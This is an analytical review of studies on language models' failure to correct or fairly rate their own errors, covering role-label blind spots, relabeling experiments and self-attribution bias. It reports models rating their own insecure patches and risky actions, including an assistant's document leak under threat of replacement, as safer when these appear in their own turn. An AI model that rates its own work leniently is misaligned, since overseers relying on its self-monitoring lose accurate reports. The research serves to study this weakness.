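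The blind spot formula is not useful here because the sample contains only mistakes the model failed to correct, which makes its accuracy in its own turn zero by construction. The formula divides that accuracy by the accuracy in the user's turn, so the blind spot is 100% whether the model catches 1% or 90% of its errors there. Tsui therefore reports only the share of errors the model catches in the user's turn.

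He calls this share a lower bound on the errors that a model had the knowledge to catch but didn't. With a different prompt, the model might also catch some of the remaining 89% to 96%, which would make the true share higher.

The share of errors the model recognizes could also be lower, because the model gets another attempt at the question, and another attempt sometimes succeeds by chance, as it did after the random cuts in Tyen and colleagues' repair experiment. With rates as low as 4.3%, even a little luck matters. Having the model answer the question again without seeing its mistake would show how much of the measured share comes from recognizing the error.

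Measuring a model's true blind spot for its own errors requires data that collections of wrong answers can't provide. Models sometimes make a mistake and retract it within the same answer. The formula should count these corrections, but the sample excludes them because the final answers are right. Suppose that a model makes 100 mistakes, retracts 40 while writing and leaves 60, and that in the user's turn it would catch the same 40 plus 10% of the rest. It would then correct 46 errors in the user's turn and 40 in its own, for a blind spot of 13%. If it retracted only 10 and left 90, it would correct 19 in the user's turn and 10 in its own, for a blind spot of 47%. The catch rate for uncorrected errors is 10% in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine the blind spot.

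As a rough illustration, suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly. If it caught 10.8% of its ten errors when they were presented as a user's, its accuracy would rise to about 91.1%. Changing 1.2% of its right answers to wrong ones would cancel that gain. At a catch rate of 4.3%, the gain would be less than half a percentage point. A model that made more errors, or whose errors were more careless, could gain more.

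The 64.5% average doesn't estimate how often models miss their mistakes in ordinary use. Every item in the benchmark contains an error, whereas in ordinary use the number of errors depends on the model and the task. The average also measures the drop in correction relative to a model's success when the same error is in the user's turn, so it leaves out errors that the model can't correct in either position. Tsui also acknowledges that injected errors may not match the mistakes a given model naturally makes. The average does show that models can leave many correctable errors uncorrected when those errors are already in their own turn.

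### What changes along with the role label

The question and the error are worded the same in both conditions, and according to Tsui only the role label differs. But moving the error also changes what comes after it. In the external condition, the user's message ends and a marker opens a new assistant turn before the model writes anything, so the model is replying to a claim. In the internal condition, the model's next token comes directly after the error, so the model is continuing a text.

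Responding to an error in the user's turn is a different task from continuing after the same error in the model's own turn. Someone who sends a question followed by an answer probably wants to know whether the answer is right, even if they don't ask. After a complete answer in the assistant's turn, the turn usually ends. In the July 2025 version of the paper, Tsui reports that empty responses were common for Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral Small, all of which have large blind spots. He counts these responses as failures, which is fair, since the user is left with a wrong answer. But they may reflect a tendency to stop after an answer more than any judgment about whether the answer is right.

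The two maths datasets partly address this. Their main test cuts off the faulty working before the model has stated a final answer, so the model normally has something left to write. The blind spot was larger on these datasets than on SCLI5, so a habit of stopping is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though it probably contributes. The July 2025 version reports a much higher blind spot once the model's turn contained a final answer. The working can also stop only just before the final answer, as in the Senate committee problem, where it already reaches 7,200.

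The external condition may also make the right answer easier to reach for a reason unrelated to spotting errors. The model starts a fresh reply, so it can ignore the user's working and solve the problem from scratch, whereas in its own turn it has to abandon reasoning already under way. The grader recorded separately whether the reply correctly critiqued the user's working, but the blind spot is calculated only from final answers. A model could therefore show a large blind spot without having detected the error in either position.

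A model that answers correctly when the error is in the user's turn has an ability it didn't use when the same error was in its own turn, however it reached the answer. This supports Tsui's central argument, but it is weaker evidence that the model fails to recognize its own errors.

The benchmark also contains no correct answers, so the results don't show how often the models would have rejected a user's correct working, and they can't be used to calculate a sensitivity or a criterion. A model that reworks everything a user sends would do well in the external condition, but the results wouldn't show how often it made correct answers wrong.

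The design also can't show that models favour text because they wrote it, since they wrote none of the text in the main test. Tsui notes that the role label and the position of the turn always change together in his experiment, so he makes claims only about conversational role, not authorship.

Whether a model treats inserted text as its own is a separate question. Wang and colleagues asked 14 models to tell original assistant turns from replaced ones, using 2,772 test items based on conversations from two public datasets. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, scoring 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. But when the models only had to continue the conversation, they almost never mentioned the replacement, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did. A model that continues from an injected error without comment may therefore have information that the text isn't its own, and may know how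 to correct the error, so its silence isn't good evidence about either.

These limits apply when others use the 64.5% figure. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites it as a reason to expect poor results when a model reviews its work in the session that produced it, though the paper states that it doesn't measure the blind spot directly. Tsui never asked the models to review their work. A request gives the model a new turn and a reason to look for mistakes, which the internal condition lacks, so the loss could be much smaller when a review is requested.

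An experiment could separate role from position by putting the error in an earlier assistant turn and following it with a neutral user message, so that the model starts a new turn in both conditions. It could also leave the text where it is and change only its label, as *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) does.

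## Moving a wrong claim from one role label to another

Tsui's two conditions differ in more than the role label, because the model continues a text in one and answers a message in the other. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed most of that difference. Every version of their test ends with the same request to check the work, so the model always starts a new reply after the error. The versions differ in the label on the message that presents the wrong claim.

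### One claim under five labels

The tested models work as agents, which write their reasoning in a marked thought block before they answer. Chen and colleagues put a false intermediate result into that block. In one maths task it is "5 × 16 = 96", although the product is 80. The claim then appears in one of five arrangements:

- only in the thought block, with no copy elsewhere
- also in a user message that includes the word "Wait", whose own effect on self-correction is in dispute
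- also in a neutral user message
- also in a tool response, as if a calculator had returned it
- also in a system message, inside a tag that labels it as memory

The copy matches the original character for character. The model is then instructed to check its reasoning and correct any intermediate result that looks wrong before giving a final answer.

A response counts as a correction only if the model names the false claim and rejects it. A response that works out 5 × 16 = 80 and reaches the right final answer without pointing out the false claim scores nothing. Qwen2.5-72B graded the responses, and a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, agreed with it on 92.5% of a sample of 200. In nearly all the disagreements, Qwen counted a correction and Llama did not.

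Chen and colleagues built their test set from tasks that models had failed under this strict score when the claim was only in the thought block, so the results can't show how common such failures are. The set also includes many problems that the models had solved, because the score counts a silent right answer as a failure.

### How often the models rejected the claim

Chen and colleagues tested 12 pairings of a model with a type of task. The tasks were school maths, puzzles about the order of objects and multiple-choice logic questions. Most pairings had 30 tasks, but some closed models had fewer because of limits on free access. Moving the wrong claim to an outside label raised the rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 of the 12 pairings.

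The figures below are for two models on maths, with 30 tasks each, so one task is worth 3.3 points. All are percentages.

| Where the claim appears | Qwen2.5-72B, claim rejected | Qwen2.5-72B, final answer right | Llama-3.3-70B, claim rejected | Llama-3.3-70B, final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought block only | 16.7 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| User message with "Wait" | 40.0 | 80.0 | 56.7 | 73.3 |
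| Neutral user message | 43.3 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Tool response | 43.3 | 76.7 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| System memory | 70.0 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 56.7 |

Llama never rejected the claim when it was only in the thought block, but rejected it in 26 of 30 tasks when a copy appeared as memory. gpt-oss-20B, a reasoning model, rejected it in 76.7% of maths tasks without a copy, and relabeling did not significantly raise that rate. DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, named and rejected the claim in all 57 trials, whatever the label. These two results fit Tsui's finding that reasoning models have small blind spots, but training for reasoning doesn't always remove them. Qwen3-30B in its reasoning mode rejected the claim in 53.3% of tasks, and the memory label raised that rate by 30 percentage points.

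An outside label doesn't always get a model to reject a wrong claim either. With the tool response label, Llama rejected only one claim on maths. In a check on the ordering puzzles, that label added only 3 to 7 points, while the memory label added 87 to 93. Chat templates render tool messages very differently, which may explain some of this.

Gemma-3-12B's results depended heavily on its template. The template has only two roles, user and model, so the software turned the memory message into a user message and dropped the tool message. The model rejected the claim in 96.7% of tasks in both the memory and neutral user conditions, which were effectively the same. With the tool message missing, the rate was 30.0%, the same as with no copy. Gemma never received a memory or tool label, so these results don't show that it distrusts memory and trusts tools, as the condition names might suggest.

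### Right answers without a rejection

The columns for final answers show that the models often answered correctly without explicitly rejecting the wrong claim. When the claim was only in the thought block, Llama rejected it in none of the 30 tasks but answered 21 correctly. Qwen rejected it in 5 and answered 23 correctly, so it reached the right answer without explicitly rejecting the claim in at least 18 tasks. Chen and colleagues call this silent re-derivation, meaning that the model solves the problem again without mentioning the mistake.

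Relabeling made the models much more likely to mention the mistake, but not clearly more likely to answer correctly. Across the eight comparisons in the table, the change in final accuracy ranged from a loss of 13.3 points to a gain of 16.7, with an average gain of about 4. None of the changes was significant, but 30 tasks are too few to show that accuracy stayed the same. For Llama with the memory label, for example, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 33 points to a gain of 7.

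Rejecting the claim didn't always lead to a correct answer either. With the memory label, Llama rejected the claim in 26 tasks but gave only 17 correct answers, so in at least nine tasks it rejected the false value and still answered incorrectly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that explicitly commits to a replacement value can get stuck with a bad one. With the tool label, Llama rejected the claim only once but gave 26 correct answers, its best result.

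Their summary, that models fail to detect self-generated errors largely because of the role label, is therefore too broad. A model that recomputes a result may have noticed the mistake without mentioning it, or may have started over without noticing anything, and the strict score counts both as failures. The experiment mainly shows that the label affects whether a model points out a wrong step. Tsui was looking for a broader effect, since he counted a response as correct whenever its final answer was right.

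A request to check the work may also make a large difference by itself. In Tsui's tests, which included no such request, the same two models reached the right answer on at most a quarter of the harder maths items when the error was in their own turn. In Chen and colleagues' tests, they did so in 70% to 77% of tasks. The gap doesn't reliably measure the effect of the request, because the problems were different and Chen and colleagues selected theirs in an unusual way.

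Explicit correction is still useful when a person or another program reads an agent's reasoning, because an unmarked false step may mislead them even when the final answer is right. A system that logs errors also needs the model to report them.

The strict score makes relabeling look better than the other methods. On Llama's maths tasks, Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification produced no explicit corrections, compared with 3.3% for the plain request and 86.7% for the memory label in the same batch. Both methods make a model go over the problem again, and according to Chen and colleagues they tended to produce right answers without naming the wrong step. GPT-4.1's score fell from 82.4% to 35.3% with Chain-of-Verification for a similar reason, as it split its response into separate checking questions that earned no credit.

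### What the controls rule out

Copying the claim under a new label also repeats it and places it right before the request to check. To separate these effects from the label's, Chen and colleagues put the second copy in another thought block instead. Qwen's rate of explicit correction rose from 16.7% to 23.3%, a difference of two tasks, compared with 70.0% when the copy was labeled as memory. Repetition and recency therefore explain little of the gain.

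Prompts that urged the model to distrust its own reasoning but left the claim under its original role label did not produce the same increase, so general suspicion doesn't explain it either.

Another control gradually increased the separation between the claim and the surrounding text. Qwen's score was 16.7% with no separation, rose to 33.3%, 36.7% and 40.0% as the wrapper around the claim became more distinct, and reached 70.0% with the full memory label. Some of the gain seems to come from giving the claim clear boundaries. But the largest increase, from 40.0% to 70.0%, came with the full memory label, and another test shows that much of that increase depends on one word.

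In that test the claim was always in a system message, and only the name of the tag changed:

| Tag around the claim | Claim rejected (%) |
|---|---|
| memory | 70.0 |
| retrieved | 63.3 |
| context | 53.3 |
| reference | 53.3 |
| note | 50.0 |
| xqzy (a nonsense word) | 30.0 |

The role is the same in every row. With a nonsense tag, the system message scored 30.0%, only two tasks more than the extra copy in the thought block. Qwen also scored 30.0% with no copy at all when Chen and colleagues reran that condition in a different batch, even though the temperature was 0 both times. So there is little evidence that the system role has much effect without a meaningful tag. It seems to matter more that the tag describes the text as something stored or retrieved, which might be out of date or wrong. There is better evidence that the user label has an effect of its own, because the neutral user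 message scored 43.3%, six tasks more than the copy in the thought block.

The gain from the memory label also depends on how the request is worded. Chen and colleagues tried four paraphrases of the request on the same 30 tasks. The label helped with all of them, but by 6.7, 40.0, 26.7 and 30.0 points, an average of about 26, compared with 53.3 for the wording in the main experiment. The paraphrase with the smallest gain asked the model to point out any wrong value by name. Chen and colleagues argue that this instruction produced part of the label's effect by itself. The score without a copy did rise, to 33.3%, but the score with the memory label fell from 70.0% to 40.0%, which their argument doesn't explain.

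Sampling luck is a less serious worry. Qwen's score without a copy averaged 16.0% over five more runs at a temperature of 0.5, close to the original 16.7%. In three runs at that temperature on 15 of the tasks, the gain from the memory label still averaged 29 points, while the gains from the tool response and from the user message with "Wait" were under ten points and not significant.

### Addressability

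Chen and colleagues explain their results with what they call addressability. They argue that a model can check the claim but hasn't learned to pick out part of its own thought as a separate object and respond to it. When the claim appears in a user message or a memory entry, the model has something to refer to. They trace this to post-training, which rewards models for responding to the content of user, tool and system messages but gives them far less practice at responding to their own thought blocks. When asked to audit its reasoning, a model solves the problem again because that is what it has practised.

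This account fits the cases where the model gave the right answer without mentioning its error, and the paraphrase that raised explicit correction by asking specifically for wrong values. A simpler explanation fits much of the same evidence. People usually reply to what someone has just said to them, and models learn from text in which they do. A reply to a message containing "5 × 16 = 96" would naturally mention the equation, while a reply to a request for a final answer need not mention every abandoned step. On this explanation, the model could refer to its earlier claim but has less reason to.

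An experiment could separate the two explanations by numbering the steps in the thought block and asking the model whether step 4 is right. This would point the model to the claim without changing the claim's role. If explicit correction then rose as high as it does with the memory label, the outside role would be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues propose a similar test, in which the request mentions a tag placed inside the thought block. They expect pointing without a change of role to fall short because the duplicate copy produced only a small gain, but a second copy doesn't tell the model where to look.

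Attempts to find a mechanism inside the models were inconclusive. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict whether Qwen would correct the claim, based on the model's final-layer representation of the claim and the request. The probe was right 57.3% of the time, no better than always guessing the more common outcome. The relevant information could be in earlier layers or be lost when the software averages over tokens, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the account.

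The first word of Qwen's reply was most often "Indeed" under the memory label, before it rejected the claim, and "Actually" under the other labels. Three other model families didn't share this pattern, so whatever leads the models to reject the claim doesn't produce one common opening. Gemma put most of its probability on words of agreement in the tool condition, and Phi-4 favored them most when the claim was in the thought block.

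A stronger test would change a model's internal representation of who wrote a text and see how its behaviour changes. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, did this for a different behaviour. They placed 150 neutral descriptions in an assistant, user or system message and compared the internal states of 25 open-weight models. In 13 models, the states for the user and system versions were more like each other than like those for the assistant version. Only seven of those 13 could also identify their own messages when asked who wrote them, and none of the 12 models without this internal difference could.

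Li and colleagues then edited this difference in six models. At each layer, they found eight directions along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most, and replaced the assistant version's values along them with the user version's. After the edit, the models claimed the message as their own at most 7% of the time. Editing along random directions had much less effect. The edit also changed how the models played a guessing game in which the right move depended on who had written an earlier message, even though nobody asked them who had written it. The models could still repeat a number from the message and multiply two numbers.

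The same edit would be a good test of the relabeling effect. An experimenter could leave the false claim in the thought block, give it the internal values of a user message and count explicit corrections. If corrections increased, the model's internal mark of its own role would be part of the cause. If they didn't, message boundaries or the wording of the tag would be more likely explanations. Twelve of the 25 models had no such mark, so a relabeling effect in those models would also suggest a different cause. Even in models that have the mark, something other than the role name may produce it. In Qwen3.8-27B, run without reasoning, removing an empty reasoning block that the template adds to assistant messages cut the probability of the model claiming a message as its own from 79% to 10%.

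Chen and colleagues' experiment also lacks a comparison with correct claims, which would need no access to a model's internals. As in Tsui's benchmark, every claim was false, so a model that objected to anything labeled as memory would have earned a perfect score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap but think models are unlikely to reject correct claims, because they seldom adopted false claims from outside. That doesn't follow, because a model that habitually rejected outside claims would also seldom adopt false ones.

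### False claims from outside

To test whether models adopt false claims, Chen and colleagues took tasks that the models already solved and introduced a false claim through a user message, a tool response or a memory entry. They counted how often the final answer followed the false claim. This happened in at most 3.3% of tasks (one in 30) in any condition, which was also the highest error rate without any false claim. They contrast this with about 83% for false claims in the model's own thoughts.

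The two percentages measure different things. The 83% matches the share of maths tasks in which Qwen failed to reject the claim explicitly, 25 out of 30. Its final answer was right in 76.7% of the same 30 tasks, so at most 23.3% of its answers could have followed the false claim. The tasks also differed, since one set contained problems the models solved and the other contained cases that had failed the strict score. Models may still be more easily misled by their own false steps than by outside ones, but any such difference is far smaller than the gap between 83% and 3.3%.

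The low adoption rate also depends on the prompt. When an added instruction presented the memory as trustworthy and told Qwen not to check it, the rate rose from 3.3% to 70%.

Stronger models show a similar resistance to bare suggestions, mostly ignoring them. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) tested eleven frontier models and one open model on questions that came with an answer suggested by the user. On trivia, between 0.6% and 5.9% of wrong suggestions influenced the frontier models' answers. The range rose to 3.1% to 11.8% on questions about common misconceptions, presumably because a popular false answer is harder to dismiss than a wrong sum. Laban and colleagues' FlipFlop experiment showed that open pressure can sway older models much more than suggestion does.

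Models can also favour the user's words when no one has asked for a correction. Pan, Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs*, found a user-assistant bias, in which models give more weight to the user's earlier statements in a conversation than to their own. In the reverse test, models mostly ignored false claims from users, but those claims were about sums, which the models could check and already knew how to solve. Text under the user's label may have more influence on what a model writes next, which would make the model more likely to dispute a claim it can check and to go along with one it can't.

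## How models rate actions they have just taken

Developers often ask a model to rate its work rather than correct it. A coding agent may score its own patch (a proposed change to a program) before anyone accepts it, and an assistant may judge the risk of a click it has just made. Rating doesn't require the model to find a better answer, so ratings can show whether placement affects the model's judgment as well as its corrections.

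Khullar and colleagues measured self-attribution bias, their term for a model's tendency to rate the same action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implies that the model took it.

### The same action in three places

In the baseline, the user's message presents the action in a fresh context, for example as "a proposed code patch", and asks the model to rate it. In the previous-turn condition, the patch appears in an earlier assistant turn, and the user asks the model to rate "the above patch". In the same-turn condition, the rating follows the patch in the same reply.

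Khullar and colleagues also varied which model had produced the action. A model's own patch can appear in the user's message, and another model's patch can appear in the assistant's turn, so the design can separate the effect of where a patch appears from the effect of which model wrote it.

| Test | What the model rates | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | Patches for real software problems, checked with the projects' own tests | The rating model or another model |
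| Code risk | Patches that followed an unsafe instruction planted in the code | The rating model or another model |
| Scripted computer use | Actions in 200 situations, half of them involving phishing or scam emails | The experimenters |
| Office emails | Leaks of confidential documents by an assistant under threat of replacement | The rating model |

The study also used simpler question sets, including science questions and ethical dilemmas. It reports ten models but lists eleven, from Claude 3.5 Haiku to GPT-5. All date from 2025 or earlier.

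### Wrong patches gained more than right ones

The code correctness test is the most informative, because it includes both good and bad patches. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated them with a statistic called AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting half:

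AUROC = P(passing patch rated higher) + ½ × P(equal ratings)

Like the sensitivity d′ defined earlier, AUROC measures how well a judge tells right from wrong, but it doesn't require a cutoff between acceptance and rejection. Adding one point to every rating wouldn't change it. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ratings are no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

| Where the patch appears | AUROC, model's own patches | AUROC, another model's patches |
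|---|---|---|
| User's message, fresh context | 0.99 | – |
| Earlier assistant turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same assistant turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The model misordered about 1 in 100 pairs in the fresh context and about 11 in 100 in the same turn, counting each tie as half an error. If the ratings followed bell curves of equal width, these AUROCs would correspond to sensitivities of about 3.3 in the fresh context, 2.0 in the next turn and 1.7 in the same turn.

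AUROC fell because failing patches gained more points than passing ones when the model rated its own work. Part of this difference may come from the scale, since patches already rated near the top have little room to rise. For example, if two passing patches score 9 and 10 and two failing ones score 5 and 7, the AUROC is 1. If the model adds three points to each score, up to a maximum of 10, both passing patches score 10 and the failing ones score 8 and 10. Two of the four pairs of passing and failing patches are now tied, and the AUROC drops to 0.75. A stricter cutoff could correct for an equal increase in every score, but it can't separate tied scores.

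It is also unclear which models the table describes. According to the caption of the matching figure, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's, but the text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor. If the caption is right, the two columns show different judges rating the same patches, so some of the difference could come from the judges. The study's wider comparison of raters and authors, described below, is less affected by this problem.

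Khullar and colleagues kept only patches that contained a security flaw, so their code risk test can't show whether models became worse at telling safe patches from insecure ones or just more lenient toward all patches. Still, the leniency can affect decisions. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when the conversation implied that they had written it. The ratio doesn't give the approval rates, since a rise from 2% to 10% and one from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

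In the office simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context but 0 when the leak was in its own turn. Such reversals were uncommon in the computer-use tests, but those in the model's favour were five to ten times as common as those against it.

### Risk ratings after a scripted click

An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), reports average risk ratings for 65 high-risk computer-use scenarios, such as clicking a phishing link. Models rated the risk at 82 out of 100 before the action and at 61 in a later turn, after the transcript showed them taking it. When they rated it in the same turn as the action, the rating fell by 15.6 points.

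Two features of this test make the result harder to interpret. In the baseline, the model rates an action it might take, while in the other conditions it rates one that has already happened. A model might reasonably lower its estimate of the risk if the click has had no visible consequences. Some models also refused to accept that they had taken a harmful action, or substituted a safer one. Khullar and colleagues excluded those cases, so the average may underrepresent the models that objected most strongly.

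Results on the simpler tests were mixed. In the earlier version, models raised the ratings of their own open-ended answers in 34.1% of cases and lowered them in 15.9%, with an average gain of 0.97 points out of 10. When the conversation attributed an essay on an ethical dilemma to the model being tested, three of ten models rated it more favourably on average. The other seven rated it as more harmful, by up to 2.42 points (Gemma-3-27B). The bias may have been weak here because the essays were fixed texts.

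Khullar and colleagues varied how many reasoning tokens Claude Sonnet 4 could use when rating risky code, and found that longer reasoning weakened the bias in some cases but not consistently. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning makes the conversation less like the one in which the model would have produced the action. Tsui's finding that reasoning models have small blind spots therefore doesn't necessarily carry over to self-rating.

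### Saying who wrote it

Khullar and colleagues tested whether models rate a patch more leniently when told that they wrote it. They placed each insecure patch in a user message that attributed it to the rating model, attributed it to another model, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average ratings in the three cases were typically within half a point of each other on the ten-point scale. Ratings shifted much more when the model's own patch was in its own turn, even though the request there didn't mention an author.

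Two other tests found similarly small effects from labels. *Section 4b*, a summary of part of an Anthropic system card, describes a test in which Claude models rated transcripts they were told Claude had written. The label changed the ratings that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 gave by less than 0.2 points out of 10, though Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed more favouritism. In *The Quiet Bundling*, two coding agents rated 25 Python snippets that were randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or no author. Neither agent favoured its own company's label.

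However, changing the placement also changes the lead-up to the patch and the wording of the request. A commenter on Khullar and colleagues' post about the study asked how much of the effect came from the lead-up.

The study's best evidence against a simple wording effect comes from varying which model wrote the patch and which model rated it. If the baseline prompt merely made models harsher, ratings should be higher in the other conditions no matter which model wrote the patch. In the coding tests, the increase was largest when the same model wrote and rated the patch, and it often disappeared when different models did. Wording alone can't easily explain this pattern, though it could still matter in combination with authorship.

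With no cue about authorship, models were also barely more lenient toward their own patches than toward other models' patches. They were much more lenient when the text was in their own turn and they had actually written it.

A model may be able to tell when a patch in the assistant's turn is its own. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models can recognize their own output from a sentence or two out of context, so another model's patch in that turn might look inserted. But recognition can't fully explain the leniency, because models weren't noticeably lenient toward their own patches in the user's message.

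The pattern has exceptions. Models also lowered their risk ratings in the scripted computer-use scenarios, where they had produced none of the actions, and some showed the bias on other models' risky code or stories. Another commenter on the post noted that nearly all the other models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches lower than those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano, which suggests that some of the coding ratings are a weak measure of quality. The high AUROC in the fresh context doesn't rule this out for every model in the comparison.

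If developers test a self-monitoring model only on a fixed set of patches written by others, the same-turn and previous-turn formats could look as reliable as a fresh context. The developers could then miss the drop in reliability that appears when the model rates its own patches.

### Favouring one's own text among alternatives

Self-attribution bias is a change in how a model rates a text when the same text is presented differently. It is easily confused with self-preference, in which a model chooses its own text over others or scores it higher. A model could prefer its own answer to others and still give that answer the same rating in a new context.

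Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, defined self-preference as a model scoring its own output higher than others' when human judges consider them equal. They found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own text from other text better than chance. When they fine-tuned models to different levels of self-recognition, self-preference rose roughly in line with self-recognition.

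Later work has reduced the estimated size of the effect. A model that answers a question wrongly may also be a poor judge of answers to it, and may choose its own wrong answer partly by chance. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. Only the extra support for the judge's own answer counts as self-preference:

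excess = P(judge chooses its own inferior answer) − P(judge chooses another model's inferior answer)

On a reading test, Llama 4 Scout gave its own wrong answers an average vote probability of 35.3%, only 6.5 percentage points higher than the roughly 28.8% it gave other models' wrong answers. On the same test, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers 6.5 points less than other models'. But on a test of general helpfulness, Gemma-2-9B gave its own wrong answers 22.9 points more than other models'.

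Across 16 models and nine datasets, about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant with this control. There was only limited evidence that asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the bias. Khullar and colleagues' main comparison avoids the problem differently, because the same model rates the same patch in each context. A patch that is hard for the model to assess is equally hard in the fresh context.

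### Keeping an answer that is still in view

Whether a model changes an answer can also reveal a bias toward its own work. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then had the model answer again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". The second prompt also included advice from a fictitious second model, which supported the first answer, opposed it or was also hidden.

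The figures below show how often the final answer differed from the first one, whether or not the model could see the first one.

| Model and situation | Changed, first answer hidden (%) | Changed, first answer shown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, all advice | 32.5 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, opposing advice | 85.0 | 39.2 |
| GPT-4o, no advice | 35.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o, opposing advice | 87.9 | 83.8 |
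| o1-preview, all advice | 42.6 | 18.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B, first answer credited to another model | 31.3 | 33.2 |

Changes in confidence are better evidence of bias than how often a model keeps its first answer. Keeping an answer isn't a mistake if nothing has changed, and a model that isn't shown its first answer may choose differently because of random sampling. Kumaran and colleagues calculated Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, then compared it with the confidence that the available evidence justified. In trials without advice, the two matched almost exactly when the first answer was hidden. When it was visible, Gemma's confidence was too high by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer gave it no new evidence.

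The same models overreacted to disagreement. Bayes' rule gives the justified response to opposing advice. With two options, a model that is 80% sure of its answer and meets opposing advice with 70% accuracy should end up with a confidence of

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

When Gemma's first answer was hidden, opposing advice changed its confidence by about 2.6 times as much as this rule prescribes, averaged over different levels of accuracy. Supporting advice changed it by about the right amount. A model can therefore be too confident in an answer it sees as its own and still give it up too readily when someone disagrees, as many models did in Laban and colleagues' FlipFlop experiment.

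The last row of the table seems to contradict Khullar and colleagues' finding that telling models who wrote a patch hardly affected their ratings. Telling Gemma that the visible answer came from another model eliminated the effect. But Khullar and colleagues labelled a patch in the user's message, while Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that an answer already visible in the conversation wasn't its own. A label may do little to make a model treat outside text as its own, yet still cancel the impression of authorship created by an answer's placement. Kumaran and colleagues also told Gemma that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which might have reduced its trust in the answer regardless of who wrote it.

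*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* reports that models may evaluate options in ways that support their earlier choices. The study tested 19 models on tasks adapted from research on people.

A model's self-rating might also reflect how committed it is to its answer, rather than how likely the answer is to be right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked models to answer a question and state their confidence. The models later saw their answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". For four non-reasoning models on two tests, stated confidence on a labeled scale separated right from wrong answers only weakly, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.65. It predicted whether the model would give the answer to the user better, with AUROCs 0.05 to 0.26 higher. The probabilities that the models assigned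 to their answers predicted correctness better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.80.

This suggests that a model's rating of its own answer may partly measure its readiness to stand by that answer. This explanation may not apply to the patches, which models could rate very accurately in a fresh context.

### Why injected errors can still produce a blind spot

Tsui found a large gap using errors that the tested models hadn't written, but self-attribution bias was often absent for other models' text. These results are compatible because the tasks differ.

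Khullar and colleagues always asked for a rating, but Tsui never requested a review. A request may be enough to make a model examine inserted text that it would otherwise continue without comment. Another experiment by Kumaran and colleagues fits this explanation. They asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, then replaced its correct answer with the wrong one and invited it to answer again. Gemma changed the answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% when its own answer was visible. These rates average over different kinds of advice, which may have prompted some of the corrections, but Gemma clearly didn't accept an answer just because it was presented as Gemma's own.

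To pass Tsui's test, a model must abandon the error and reach the right answer, but to rate an action it only has to give a number. A model that continues from a false step might still rate that step as wrong if asked. Missing knowledge might explain why Tsui's models caught so few of their own uncorrected maths errors, even when those errors appeared in the user's turn. It can't explain the fall in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.89, because the ratings had separated the same patches almost perfectly in a fresh context.

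A model may therefore be less likely to correct an error when it continues a text without being asked to check it, regardless of who wrote the error. Who actually wrote it may matter more when the model is asked for a judgment. Neither study tested all the combinations. A full test would place the model's own errors, matched errors by other models, and correct work in the assistant's turn, with and without a request for a rating.

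## Review in a new session or by another model

Khullar and colleagues found that models were best at telling good patches from bad ones in a fresh context, which seems to support the common advice to have a model review its work in a new session. But a new session changes more than one thing, including who appears to have written the work. If only one of these changes matters, a developer could make that change and keep the rest of the conversation.

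### What a new session changes

| Variable | Review in the same session | Review in a fresh context |
|---|---|---|
| Role label | The work is in the assistant's turn | The work is usually in the user's message |
| Earlier reasoning | The reviewer sees the steps and decisions that led to the work | The reviewer sees only the result |
| Instructions | The original instructions still apply, followed by a request to check | A prompt written for reviewing often replaces them |
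| Length | The text can run to tens of thousands of tokens | The text is often a few thousand tokens |
| Purpose | The reviewer knows what the user wanted | The reviewer knows only what the prompt explains |

A developer could vary each of these separately, for example by giving a new session the original reasoning or by pasting the work into a user message in the old session. The experiments in earlier sections mostly tested the role label. There is less evidence about the other variables, but instructions and length both seem to matter.

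*SVSR* (2026), a study of models that reason about images and text, compared two ways of checking an answer. Models that re-solved the problem leaned strongly toward calling the answer correct. Looking for a contradiction made their verdicts more balanced but less accurate overall. Changing the review prompt could therefore shift a model's verdicts even within the same session.

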